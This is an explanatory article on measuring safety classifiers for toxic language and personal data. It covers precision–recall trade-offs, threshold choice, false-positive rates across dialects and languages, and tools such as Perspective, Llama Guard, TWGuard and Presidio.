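A precision–recall curve plots precision on the vertical axis against recall on the horizontal axis for every threshold. The three thresholds in the first table are three points on one curve. A team can use the curve to find the highest precision available at the recall it needs, or to see where a small gain in recall starts to bring a large drop in precision.

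The area under the precision-recall curve summarises the curve in one number. A perfect classifier scores 1, and random scores get roughly the share of positive examples in the test set. Chu and colleagues report an area of 0.970 for TWGuard and 0.654 for the model they started from, on a test set where random scores would get about 0.2. The area doesn't depend on any one threshold, but it includes parts of the curve that the product will never use.

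The precision-recall curve changes with prevalence. If 0.1% of the invented product's traffic were harmful instead of 1%, precision would drop from 33% to about 5% at the low threshold, from 82% to about 31% at the middle one, and from 97% to about 75% at the high one. A team can therefore compare two classifiers' curves only if both come from the same test set, or from sets with the same prevalence and similar messages.

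An ROC curve plots recall against the false-positive rate, neither of which depends directly on the prevalence. But when harm is rare, only the far left of the plot is relevant. All three thresholds in the first table fall within the leftmost 2% of the horizontal axis. The area under the whole curve mostly reflects thresholds that would flag far too many harmless messages.

To measure recall at a fixed false-positive rate, a team first decides what share of harmless messages it can tolerate flagging, perhaps 1%. With 10,000 harmless test messages, it then chooses a threshold that flags no more than 100 of them. Recall is the share of harmful messages that score above that threshold.

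The false-positive rate suits rare harms. Almost all live messages are harmless, so the team can estimate the number of false alarms without knowing the prevalence. At a rate of 1%, a product that receives a million messages a day will have close to 10,000 false alarms a day, whether 100 or 1,000 of the messages are harmful. The team can also measure recall on a separate set of harmful examples without distorting the false-positive rate.

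The team still has to consider the prevalence of harmful messages when choosing the false positive rate. The earlier calculation shows that at a rate of 1%, precision can't exceed 9.1% when 0.1% of messages are harmful. That may be acceptable for logging, but hardly for blocking. Measuring a much lower rate takes many more harmless test messages.

A classifier that is more accurate overall can catch less unsafe text when the false-positive rate must be very low. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to write out its reasoning before classifying text as safe or unsafe. At the default threshold, it caught 76.9% of unsafe text and flagged 15.3% of safe text. When they limited the false-positive rate to 1%, recall fell to 13.8%. Without the reasoning step, the classifier was less accurate overall, but its recall at the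 1% limit was 40.0%. If 1% of the text were unsafe, precision at that limit would be about 12% with reasoning and 29% without it.

Reasoning pushed the classifier's scores towards 0 and 1, even when it was wrong. In one example, a language model first gave a safe message a 9% probability of being unsafe, then raised it to 99% after reasoning. A threshold high enough to remove a false alarm like that would also remove many correct flags. Na found the same problem in a reasoning guardrail for text and images, where 99.8% of scores were at 0 or 1. At a false-positive rate of 1%, that guardrail kept only about a tenth of its recall.

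Asking a model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 works even less well. Chegini and colleagues tried this with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, with its reasoning turned off. Average recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 10.0%, compared with 30.6% when they took the score from the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe". On five of the nine datasets, the stated confidence gave a recall of zero, probably because the model uses only a few different numbers, so many messages share the same score. If 3% of harmless messages share the top score of 100, the team must either flag all of them and exceed the 1% limit, or flag nothing.

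## How are toxic messages detected, and why do products favour precision?

Product teams often set a high threshold for toxicity and accept that some abuse will get through. They do so partly because of how the classifiers work and partly because people disagree about what counts as toxic.

### Word lists

The simplest detector splits a message into words and flags it if any of them is on a list of banned words. It is fast, and a moderator can see which word caused the flag. But it misses deliberate misspellings and insults made of ordinary words.

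A list also can't tell apart different uses of the same word. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, compare sentences from HateCheck, a public test suite for hate-speech detectors. "We fought hard for queer rights" is harmless, while "That's only natural for a queer like you" is an attack. A list flags both sentences if it includes "queer" and passes both if it doesn't.

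### Fine-tuned classifiers

A fine-tuned classifier is a neural network that has already learned general patterns of language and that developers train further on comments people have labelled, so it can take the whole sentence into account. The best-known example is Perspective API, which Google's Jigsaw unit has offered since 2017. It gives separate scores for overall toxicity, threats, insults, profanity and attacks on identity. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it covered 18 languages and handled 500 million requests a day at its peak. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the API's last day of service.

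Perspective defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to make people leave the discussion. But the people who labelled its training comments were told that either condition was enough, so the classifier learned a broader definition than the one its users had read.

Its scores are also hard to interpret. According to the GitHub explanation mentioned earlier, a score is the share of people who would find the comment toxic. Hartmann and colleagues reject that interpretation because Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset that was half toxic, and because the scores don't match how often annotators agree. A team therefore has to calibrate the scores before using them as probabilities.

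Jigsaw also retrained the model without giving users a fixed version to refer to. When researchers rescored a well-known collection of prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. The number of flags in a product with a fixed threshold could have fallen by a similar amount, even if nothing in the product had changed. OpenAI's moderation service, which sorts text into 13 fixed categories such as hate and violence, has the same risk because its "latest" label can point to a different model over time.

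### Guardrail models and written policies

Meta's Llama Guard is a language model trained to classify conversations. It takes a list of harm categories and the text as input, then labels the text "safe" or "unsafe", adding the category if it is unsafe. Such models also detect harms other than toxicity. The list behind ExpGuard, the guardrail model for finance, medicine and law, has 13 categories. Hate speech and harassment cover most toxic language, while others cover fraud, weapons and unqualified professional advice. ExpGuard returns only "safe" or "unsafe", so a product can't use it to log insults but block requests for weapons.

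Chu and colleagues tested Qwen3Guard on their Taiwanese prompts, counting its middle label, "Controversial", both as safe and as unsafe. Counting it as unsafe improved F1 but tripled the false-positive rate, to 3.9%. Of the 21 false alarms, 18 involved politics. One prompt asked for a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine in the voice of Taiwan's president. The middle label therefore seems to cover politically sensitive topics as well as mild harm, and a team should check which of these it would block.

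OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard has no default policy, so the developer writes one and sends it with each message. A gaming site could allow swearing at the game but forbid insults to other players, then change the rule the same day without retraining the model. The model reasons about each message before classifying it, which makes checks slower and more expensive. In the Taiwanese test, it had the highest false-positive rate of the models compared, 7.0%, but Chu and colleagues gave it Llama Guard's policy rather than one written for Taiwan.

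Fixed and written policies overlap. Llama Guard also receives its categories as text, so a developer can edit them, though the model may keep applying the definitions it learned in training. Hartmann and colleagues point out that a written policy leaves the definition of toxicity to whoever writes the prompt, and that teams rarely track prompt versions carefully. Adding a sentence to the policy can change the scores, so a team should save each version and recheck its threshold after an edit.

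### Getting a score from a model that answers in words

Llama Guard normally answers with whichever of "safe" and "unsafe" is more likely, which amounts to a threshold of about 0.5. To get a score that allows other thresholds, Chu and colleagues use the probability of the first token in the answer. The software supplies this as a logarithm, log p, so they first recover p = exp(log p). The score for "unsafe" is then

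- p, if the first token is "unsafe"
- 1 − p, if the first token is "safe"

Suppose the model's first token is "safe", with a log-probability of −0.105. The token's probability p is then 0.90, and the score is 0.10. A product with a threshold of 0.8 passes the message, while one with a threshold of 0.05 flags it, although the model answers "safe" in both cases.

The second formula counts all probability not assigned to "safe" as "unsafe". If the model gives 0.90 to "safe", 0.06 to "unsafe" and 0.04 to other tokens, the formula returns 0.10 instead of 0.06. The difference rarely matters at a threshold of 0.8, but it can at 0.05. Dividing the probability of "unsafe" by the combined probability of "safe" and "unsafe" gives 0.0625, which avoids most of the error.

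When a model reasons before giving its verdict, its first token is part of the reasoning, so the score has to come from the verdict at the end instead. In the experiments described earlier, most scores taken after reasoning were close to 0 or 1.

### The case for precision

People disagree about toxicity even when they read the same text. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* that annotators were significantly less likely to label a tweet in African American English offensive when they knew its dialect. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), annotators with more traditional views were somewhat more likely to find vulgar posts offensive (a correlation of 0.25).

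Test sets often leave out the hardest cases. Chu and colleagues selected 2,009 posts from a Taiwanese bulletin board for labelling but kept only 1,589. They dropped posts that the annotators were unsure about or that fell outside the criteria. Live traffic contains such messages too, so a classifier will probably look more accurate on the test set than it is in use.

With a high threshold, a guardrail removes mainly the messages that most people would call toxic. Suppose a forum receives 80 questionable comments. About 95% of readers object to each of 20 comments, and half object to each of the other 60. If the guardrail removes all 80, a typical reader agrees with about 61% of the removals. If it removes only the 20 clear cases, agreement rises to 95%. Measured against that reader's labels, recall drops from 100% to about 39%, but half the readers would have allowed each comment the guardrail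 misses.

False alarms also mostly affect ordinary users, because most people aren't abusive. Chu and colleagues at the Taiwanese telecoms company Chunghwa report from their own deployment that false positives can seriously harm the user experience and raise maintenance costs. Abuse in a public comment or in an AI model's answer reaches a person, but blocking a rude prompt in a private chat with the model may protect nobody, since the insult is aimed at software.

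A single missed insult usually does limited harm, and on a forum the target can mute or report the sender. The classifier also has several chances to catch someone who keeps sending abuse. If it catches 60% of abusive messages and its errors are independent, it has a 99% chance of catching at least one of five. In practice the errors aren't independent, because the classifier is likely to miss each message from a person who writes veiled insults.

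If a product team considers a false alarm four times as bad as a miss, the cost rule from the previous section gives a threshold of 0.8. That is a reasonable starting point for detecting insults if the scores are calibrated.

### Where the argument fails

A missed threat can be far worse than a missed insult, so no single toxicity threshold can suit both. A product should use separate scores for them if its classifier provides them. If missing a threat is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for threats should be 0.02. That threshold would also flag many jokes, such as "I'll kill you if you spoil the ending", so it works better for sending messages to a human reviewer than for blocking them.

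Messages about self-harm need a separate classifier or category because they often contain no abuse. A toxicity classifier may give a low score to "everyone would be better off without me". The product can respond to a flag by showing a crisis line alongside its normal answer. This does little harm to a wrongly flagged user, so the product can favour recall. Blocking the message would be a mistake because it could turn away someone asking for help.

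A service for young children can also use a lower threshold for swearing and insults, since its users lose little if it blocks a harmless joke. But a lower threshold can't catch every danger to a child. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which a 13-year-old might receive from an unknown adult, or from an older sibling about a surprise present. A classifier given only the message would score both cases the same, so it has to flag both or neither. Telling them apart requires information about who is writing and what they said before. Much of grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust to abuse them, consists of praise and small talk that a toxicity score would not pick up.

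High precision is also less important when the guardrail checks the main model's own answers. If the product asks the model to rewrite a flagged answer, a false alarm adds a few seconds and some computing, and the user may never notice.

### Who gets the false alarms?

A low overall false-positive rate can hide a high rate for one group. Suppose speakers of one dialect write 5% of a product's 99,000 harmless messages, and the classifier wrongly flags 2% of those messages and 0.1% of the rest. The overall false-positive rate is about 0.2%, but 99 of the 193 false alarms are on that group's messages.

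Several studies have found that classifiers flag African American English more often than other English. Sap, Card and colleagues trained models on widely used hate-speech datasets, and the models were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets. With all five, the classifiers predicted abuse substantially more often for African American English than for Standard American English. According to *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020), the false-positive rate on African American English could be as high as 46%.

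Early versions of Perspective had a similar problem with words for identity groups. In Jigsaw's own tests, harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" received high toxicity scores. Google explains that comments mentioning frequently targeted groups are more often toxic. If the training data contains too few harmless mentions of a group, the classifier learns to treat the word for that group as a sign of toxicity.

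Biased labels are another cause. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic. Sabadin and colleagues note that these annotators were also less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. The annotators' race made no measurable difference to their ratings of African American English. Hiring a more diverse group of annotators may therefore not be enough, and the labelling instructions need to address dialect directly.

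Researchers have tried to correct both the labels and the training. Sap, Card and colleagues showed that telling annotators a message's dialect reduces the bias in their labels. *Demoting Racial Bias* later trained classifiers to rely less on signs of dialect, because a model can learn a false link between dialect and abuse even from perfect labels. Jigsaw published its results on identity terms and ran a public competition to reduce the bias.

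These efforts haven't removed the problem. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) described the systems of its time as still linking African American English with toxicity. Progress is also hard to measure, because researchers rarely know which dialect an author speaks. That study estimated the dialect of each tweet with a separate model trained on 60 million tweets, so errors in the estimate affect the measured bias. Hartmann and colleagues add that nobody outside Jigsaw can trace the cause of Perspective's bias, because the company didn't document who labelled its data.

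Slurs that a group has reclaimed remain difficult too. HateCheck tested four models in 2021, including two commercial services, and they classified most harmless uses of reclaimed slurs as hateful, with accuracy between about 18% and 40%. The same models handled harmless swearing almost perfectly, probably because their training data contained plenty of friendly swearing but few reclaimed slurs.

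Raising the threshold reduces false alarms for speakers of a dialect, but it also lets through more of the abuse aimed at them, so it isn't a good remedy on its own. Some languages already get too little protection. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. A product with a threshold of 0.7 would block only the English one.

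Newer models still perform unevenly across languages. Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems, from a word list to two current multilingual guardrail models, in 11 languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than a native speaker at separating harmful sentences from harmless ones that look similar. The more capable systems did better in nine of the languages but performed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written in Latin letters. A team should therefore measure both error rates separately for each large group of users.

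### ExpGuard in finance, medicine and law

A classifier can also perform poorly on unfamiliar subjects. Choi and colleagues give the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations, which contains no abusive or violent words. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so hiding one could mislead investors. Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service both had an F1 below 1% on specialist prompts like this one. They were built to find other things, so the result is weak evidence of how well they detect toxicity.

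To train ExpGuard, Choi and colleagues collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful and harmless prompts about them. Three other language models then labelled the results. The table compares ExpGuard with the more general WildGuard when each may flag at most 1% of harmless text.

| Field | Prompts: ExpGuard | Prompts: WildGuard | Answers: ExpGuard | Answers: WildGuard |
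|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 86.5% | 66.8% | 83.3% | 73.6% |
| Medicine | 83.7% | 59.3% | 42.7% | 47.7% |
| Law | 88.5% | 74.9% | 66.7% | 71.2% |

ExpGuard's recall on prompts is much higher in all three fields. Specialist training data explains much of the difference. Without that data, the F1 for prompts fell from 93.3% to 85.3%, close to WildGuard's 84.4%.

For answers, ExpGuard does better than WildGuard only in finance, and their average recall over the three fields is the same, 64.2%. At their default thresholds, ExpGuard has a much higher F1 (92.7% against 77.4%), but it flags 6.8% of harmless answers, while WildGuard flags 1.1%. A product that can't accept that many false alarms would lose most of that advantage.

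The results for answers are also imprecise. The published error rates imply that the test contains only about 187 harmless medical answers, so the 1% limit allows only one false alarm, and two unusual answers could change the recall considerably.

The test resembles the training data because the same process produced both. Bank employees checked the labels in finance, but no doctors or lawyers checked the others. Some labels are also debatable. For example, the dataset labels a question about arbitrage betting (placing bets with several bookmakers to guarantee a profit) as harmful, although the practice isn't always illegal, according to the dataset's own explanation. A betting company would probably want to allow that question.

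ExpGuard's default threshold doesn't transfer well either. The model flags 2.4% of harmless specialist prompts, but an average of 14.8% of harmless prompts in five public datasets. A bank whose assistant also answers everyday questions would need to test the model on both kinds of prompt before using it.

### TWGuard in Taiwan

Chu and colleagues studied a change of place instead of subject. The meaning of a Mandarin word can vary by region. For example, 媳婦 commonly means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often "wife" in other Mandarin-speaking regions. Policies can vary too, so a prompt about same-sex marriage may need a different label in Singapore than in Taiwan.

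TWGuard is a version of Llama Guard 3 fine-tuned on 16,267 prompts from Taiwanese sources. Before this training, Llama Guard 3 missed 58 of the 133 harmful prompts in the test. About 69% of the missed prompts used a style of rhetorical question popular on Taiwanese forums. In one, the writer asked how many years it would take for gay people to die out now that they could marry. Another contained a vulgar word from Taiwanese Hokkien, a Chinese language distinct from Mandarin, written in characters chosen for their sound.

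TWGuard's training raised recall from 56.4% to 94.0% and cut the false-positive rate from 2.6% to 0.2%. Changing the threshold alone can't reduce both kinds of error, so the model must have become better at separating harmful prompts from harmless ones. TWGuard also had a higher F1 than Qwen3Guard, whose training data included roughly 107,000 Mandarin prompts. Local examples were evidently more useful here than a larger amount of general Mandarin data.

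A team may not need 16,000 training examples. A version trained on only 1,078 had a recall of 97.7% and a false-positive rate of 1.7%, both better than the original Llama Guard 3. Finding harmful examples still takes work. Chu and colleagues selected 2,939 messages for human labelling and found 669 harmful ones, 621 of them from the same bulletin board.

The false-positive rates would probably be higher on live traffic. The harmless prompts came from messages that Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service had given low toxicity scores, so the test may contain few harmless messages that look toxic, such as friendly insults or reclaimed slurs.

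There is some evidence that the local training didn't make the model worse on other data. On ToxicChat, the collection of real user prompts, TWGuard had an F1 of 64.5%, compared with 53.8% for Llama Guard 3. Choi and colleagues measured 53.7% for Llama Guard 3, so the comparison doesn't depend on one unusually low result. Chu and colleagues suggest that both datasets contain the informal wording and unclear intentions of real users, which may matter more than the difference in language.

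## How is personal data detected, and which error costs more?

A personal-data detector usually marks the exact words or digits it finds, so a product can mask them instead of blocking the whole message. Products that block messages mostly need high precision, as they do when filtering toxicity, but those that mask data often do better with high recall, especially in health records.

### How Presidio works

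Microsoft Presidio is an open-source tool for finding and masking personal data, and OpenAI's guardrails package installs it as a dependency. If a customer writes, "I'm Maria Lopez, my zip code is 90210 and my card is 4111 1111 1111 1111," Presidio runs a set of detectors, called recognizers, over the sentence.

The simplest recognizers look for a pattern. A US zip code is five digits, but so are many prices and product codes, so Microsoft Presidio's *Example 6*, a tutorial that builds a zip-code recognizer, gives a five-digit match a score of only 0.01. A card-number recognizer also runs a checksum, a test that the digits of a valid number must pass. Maria's card number passes, so its score rises to 1.0.

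People's names have no fixed format, so Presidio finds them with named-entity recognition, in which a trained model uses the words and their context to identify the names of people, places and organisations.

Presidio then looks for context words near each match. If "zip" appears near 90210, Presidio adds 0.35 to the match's score of 0.01, then raises the result to 0.4, the minimum for a match with context. Context words can also come from outside the text, for example from a spreadsheet column heading.

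The result is a list of spans, each with a type, a start and end position, and a score. Microsoft Presidio's default threshold is zero, so it returns even the weakest matches unless the team raises the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, it would flag Maria's zip code but ignore a price of 90210 yen. Presidio can also report which recognizer, pattern and context words produced each score, which helps a team trace a false alarm.

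Finally, a separate component replaces each span with a placeholder, deletes it, or encrypts it so that the product can restore it later. A product can also use the spans to block the whole message. Bifrost, a gateway that companies put in front of language models, lets customers choose between detecting, blocking and redacting what Presidio finds.

### Card numbers and order numbers

Card numbers use the Luhn checksum. Starting from the right, the check doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds these results to the remaining digits. The number passes if the total is divisible by 10. For Maria's card, the doubled digits add up to 22 and the others to 8, for a total of 30.

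The Luhn check catches any single mistyped digit, but passing it is weak evidence that a number belongs to a card. For any first 15 digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits passes. If a shop uses 16-digit order numbers, about 100 of every 1,000 will therefore pass, even if they are consecutive. If customers send 1,000 of these order numbers and 20 real card numbers, about 120 numbers will pass and only 20 of them will be card numbers, a precision of about 17%.

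Raising the threshold can't fix this in Presidio, because any number that passes the checksum scores 1.0 by default, regardless of the surrounding words. In Microsoft's data-protection software, according to *Credit card number*, a number that passes the checksum gets a confidence of 65, which rises to 85 if an expiry date or a phrase like "security code" appears within 300 characters. If the shop acted only on the higher level, it would miss a card number that a customer sends on its own. A simpler remedy is to start order numbers with digits that no card issuer uses and have the pattern check the opening digits.

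Requiring a valid checksum also causes misses. If Maria mistypes one digit, the check fails and the detector may ignore a number with 15 of its 16 digits correct. *Pattern recognizers*, documentation from the PDF software company Pdftools, describes a setting that lowers a match's score after a failed checksum instead of rejecting the match. The company recommends this setting when misses are worse than false alarms.

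Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, don't use the checksum to detect card numbers. Their labelling rules depend on how the writer describes the number. "My credit card number is 1234-5678-9012-3456" counts even though the number fails the checksum, and "Your order number is 4111 1111 1111 1111" doesn't count even though it passes.

### Newer detectors

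Many newer detectors use a neural network for most or all of this work. OpenAI's Privacy Filter, which anyone can download, assigns each token to one of eight categories, such as private phone numbers, or to none. It then chooses the most plausible sequence of labels, which makes it less likely to mark only half a phone number. Developers can adjust this step to favour precision or recall.

GLiNER models take category names as input along with the text, so a team can add a category such as "patient number" without retraining. A general language model can also list the personal data in a text, but if the model runs on another company's servers, the product has to send that company the unmasked data.

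de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026), in *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, report a precision of 94.0% and a recall of 98.0% on a large synthetic dataset, counting tokens. Independent tests found much lower figures on most kinds of text. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the model on 32 datasets and counted a detection only if it had exactly the right start and end. *Mind the Gap* (2026) compared Presidio with a Qwen language model on familiar and unfamiliar text, and *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) tried Presidio on tutoring conversations.

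| Detector | Text | Precision | Recall | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter | General synthetic | 86.2% | 84.9% | Uppala |
| Privacy Filter | Customer support | 46.2% | 84.1% | Uppala |
| Privacy Filter | Financial | 63.8% | 49.0% | Uppala |
| Privacy Filter | Medical, synthetic | 32.4% | 81.8% | Uppala |
| Presidio | Familiar | 75.5% | 89.3% | *Mind the Gap* |
| Presidio | Unfamiliar | 74.4% | 78.0% | *Mind the Gap* |
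| Qwen | Familiar | 92.5% | 91.7% | *Mind the Gap* |
| Qwen | Unfamiliar | 92.0% | 78.7% | *Mind the Gap* |
| Presidio (large version) | Maths tutoring | 25.4% | 74.7% | *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* |

On unfamiliar text, Presidio and Qwen kept their precision but lost 11 to 13 percentage points of recall. A team might not notice the drop, because the flags it reviews would look as accurate as before and it wouldn't see the personal data that was missed.

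The low precision on medical text is partly due to the labels. The dataset, SPY, labels only information about the person who wrote the text, so a correctly detected doctor's name counts as a false alarm. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) reports only recall on SPY for this reason. When de Bourcy and colleagues trained Privacy Filter on a tenth of SPY's training data, precision per token rose from 41% to 96%, so the model had probably been following a different policy from SPY's on what to flag.

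Privacy Filter also depends heavily on context. In a test on simple English sentences, it found 92% of phone numbers when a phrase such as "my home landline number" came before the number, 57% when the phrase came after it, and 32% without one. That could cause misses in chats, where a customer often answers "What's your phone number?" with just the number. A guardrail that also reads the assistant's question would probably catch more of these numbers.

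Context can be misleading too. In another of OpenAI's tests, a customer's gift-card number is described as "a dice-roll sequence", but the detector should still flag it. Hsu and Berlin's rules count a number as a card number only if the text identifies it as one, so a detector that follows them would probably ignore it.

Hsu and Berlin, who work at Cisco, tested their own detector against others. They set a separate threshold for each type of data, so that each detector wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of 100,000 real chatbot conversations for that type. On one dataset, Cisco's detector found 97.6% of the card numbers, compared with 68.5% for NVIDIA's version of GLiNER. Privacy Filter did better on phone numbers, finding 94.8% while Cisco's detector found 90.4%. Because false flags can add up across types, a product that checks all 12 could wrongly flag up to 1.2% of conversations.

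These recall figures also depend on which labels are used. The same output from Cisco's detector had 92.3% recall on social security numbers when measured against Cisco's own labels, but only 23.7% against the dataset's original ones. For several types of identifier, the original labels include many strings with no supporting context, such as the "YV9022888" in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which is labeled as a passport number. Two language models reviewed a sample of the labels Cisco had removed and agreed with the removal about 70% of the time.

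Kumar's *Benchmarking LLM Guardrail Providers* reports 100% precision and 86.5% recall for Microsoft's Azure service. Kumar's company, TrueFoundry, sells a gateway that includes the service, and it wrote the 400 test messages. Only 185 of them contained no personal data. None of those triggered a false alarm, but that result is still consistent with a false-positive rate of up to about 1.6%. At that rate, precision would be about 35% if one message in 100 contained personal data.

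### Identifiers, documents and people

Recall can be calculated over identifiers, messages, documents or people, and this choice can make the same detector look excellent or poor. Suppose each document contains ten identifiers and the detector finds each one with the same probability, independently of the others.

| Recall per identifier | Finds at least one of ten | Finds all ten |
|---|---|---|
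| 50% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 80% | Almost 100% | 11% |
| 95% | Almost 100% | 60% |
| 99% | Almost 100% | 90% |
| 99.5% | Almost 100% | 95% |

At 95% recall, the chance of finding all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so four documents in ten still contain an identifier.

The evaluation tool in OpenAI's guardrails library labels each message as containing personal data or not, so a guardrail that finds only one of a message's ten identifiers gets full credit. This measure is right for blocking, because one identifier is enough to stop the message. But a product that masks personal data needs to find all ten, and a high per-message score doesn't show that it will.

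Misses are rarely independent, so a team has to count clean documents directly. Suppose 100 documents contain 10 identifiers each, and a detector misses 50 of the 1,000. The number of documents with no misses is 50 if each miss falls in a different document, but 95 if all the misses fall in five.

Counting by person can also reveal patients whom the detector misses every time. Suppose 20 patients each appear in five letters, and the detector misses one patient's unusual name every time but finds all the others. It finds 95% of the names, but that patient is exposed in all five letters. A person can also reveal their job, village and age in separate messages that each look harmless but together may identify them. *CAMP* (2026), which proposes masking across a whole conversation, lists Presidio and three other methods as working on one turn at a time.

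The error count also depends on how partial matches are scored. If a detector masks only "Lopez" in "Maria Lopez", exact matching counts a miss and a false alarm, while partial matching counts a success. Neither method reliably measures privacy. Exact matching rejects a mask over "Maria Lopez, my", even though the whole name is hidden, and partial matching accepts a mask that covers 12 digits of a card number and leaves four visible. For redaction, a team can instead count the sensitive characters left unmasked.

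The matching rule can change the score considerably. When de Bourcy and colleagues tested Privacy Filter on passwords and keys in software code, its F1 was 84% per token but 62% for exact spans. A medical de-identification competition from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center has one track that requires the right type and position, and another that requires only finding the sensitive text. The second is closer to what masking needs. *PIIBench* (2026) requires an exact span and type, and reports 15% precision and 13% recall for Presidio.

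Identifying the type of personal data correctly still matters if the product treats types differently. Hsu and Berlin describe a product that blocks tax numbers but only monitors phone numbers. If the detector mistakes a tax number for a phone number, the product lets the tax number through.

### The case for precision

False alarms do the most damage when they stop someone from using the product. Future AGI sells evaluation tools, and its *Evaluating LLM PII Detection (2026)* describes a chatbot that blocks a customer for writing "I forgot my account number". The message contains no number, and the customer needs help because they forgot it.

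Masking can also remove information that the task needs, such as the numbers in an equation that a student wants help with. In the tutoring test, about three-quarters of Presidio's detections were wrong, largely because it flagged numbers in the maths as personal data. Several language models had similar recall and much better precision, so the tutoring company could reduce false alarms without accepting more leaks.

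OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter includes a sample email with the same problem. The filter masks a product launch date and a project file number, although neither appears to identify a private person and the recipient needs both. It also replaces the sender and the recipient with the same placeholder, so an assistant drafting a reply couldn't tell who was writing to whom. Dates also caused 44.5% of the filter's false alarms in an outside test on 100 sample texts, reported in *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026).

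Some correctly detected personal data should also be left in the text. The answer to a question about a medicine may depend on the user's age, but not on her name. *CAPID* (2026) trained a small language model to judge whether each personal detail is relevant to the question. Training raised its accuracy from 51% to 93% on the study's own test.

### The case for recall

A company can correct a false alarm by apologising and answering the question, but it can't retrieve a leaked identifier from everyone who has copied it. A leaked card number does less lasting harm than a leaked diagnosis or date of birth, because a bank can replace the card within days. Researchers who remove identities from health records therefore usually prioritise recall over precision.

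The documentation of Microsoft Presidio likewise describes recall as often more important than precision, and recommends a version of F1 called F2:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

F2 counts a miss as heavily as four false alarms, so using it instead of F1 can change which detector looks better. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports tests on legal and medical text in which one older GLiNER model had about 50% precision and 31% recall, while Privacy Filter had about 26% and 66%. Their F1 scores are nearly equal, at 0.38 and 0.37, but their F2 scores are 0.34 and 0.50. If a hospital considers a miss much more than four times as bad as a false alarm, even F2 gives recall too little weight.

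Current detectors fall well short of what medical records need, although most of the evidence comes from synthetic text. On the medical part of SPY, Uppala measured a recall of 81.8% for Privacy Filter and 94.9% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model. If each record had ten identifiers and misses were independent, Privacy Filter would find all ten in about 13% of records, and GPT-4o in about 59%. These estimates may be too low, because a detection with slightly wrong boundaries counts as a miss even if it hides the identifier.

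An average can also hide misses among the most sensitive data. *REDACT* (2026) divided personal data into sensitivity levels. At the highest level, Presidio found 7% of items, GPT-4.1 found 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 77%. Presidio also found only 2% of partial identifiers and 7% of disguised ones. The exact figures for the highest level are uncertain because the benchmark's raters agreed only weakly, after correcting for chance, on which items belonged in each level.

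Favouring recall has drawbacks even in medicine, where a detector that masks every surname may delete "Parkinson's" from a diagnosis. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that missing personal data and redacting too much can both do harm in medical and legal work, since too much redaction removes facts that a reviewer needs. They recommend keeping a way for people to review such cases.

### Blocking, masking and the two sides of the model

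Much of the disagreement disappears once a team specifies what the guardrail does and where it runs.

| Guardrail | Result of a false alarm | Result of a miss | Usually favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the prompt | The user gets no answer | The model receives the data | Precision |
| Masks the prompt | The model loses a detail | The model receives the data | Recall for numbers, precision for details the task needs |
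| Masks the answer | The answer has a gap | Someone may see another person's data | Recall for other people's data |
| Masks stored logs | The log is harder to read | Another copy of the data remains | Recall |

False alarms are less harmful if the product restores masked data afterward. If a customer asks for a birthday poem for Anna, the product can send the model "PERSON_1" and put the name back in the finished poem. The product can then use a low threshold for detecting names, because users usually won't notice when it masks something by mistake. Each person needs a separate placeholder, and the method fails if the model needs to know something about the original value, such as when the poem has to rhyme with "Anna".

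An output guardrail that can compare addresses with the customer's account, as in the earlier shop example, can let her own address through and favour recall for all others. Without that comparison, a guardrail with high recall would also mask the address she asked for.

A product can also set different thresholds for different types of personal data. Blocking or masking a card number rarely harms the answer, so a low threshold is reasonable if the detector can tell card numbers from order numbers. Names need more care because many ordinary requests depend on them. If a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm, the rule described earlier gives a threshold of 0.2, but only for calibrated scores. Presidio's score of 0.4 for a zip code, for example, comes from a fixed rule and isn't a 40% probability.

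### Names of public figures

A social security number is sensitive whoever it belongs to, but a name may not be. Masking "Marie Curie" in a history question would make it impossible to answer. Public figures still have private data, so a politician's name can stay in an answer but her home address should not. OpenAI has trained an internal version of Privacy Filter to make some of these distinctions, for example between a private address and an official state residence.

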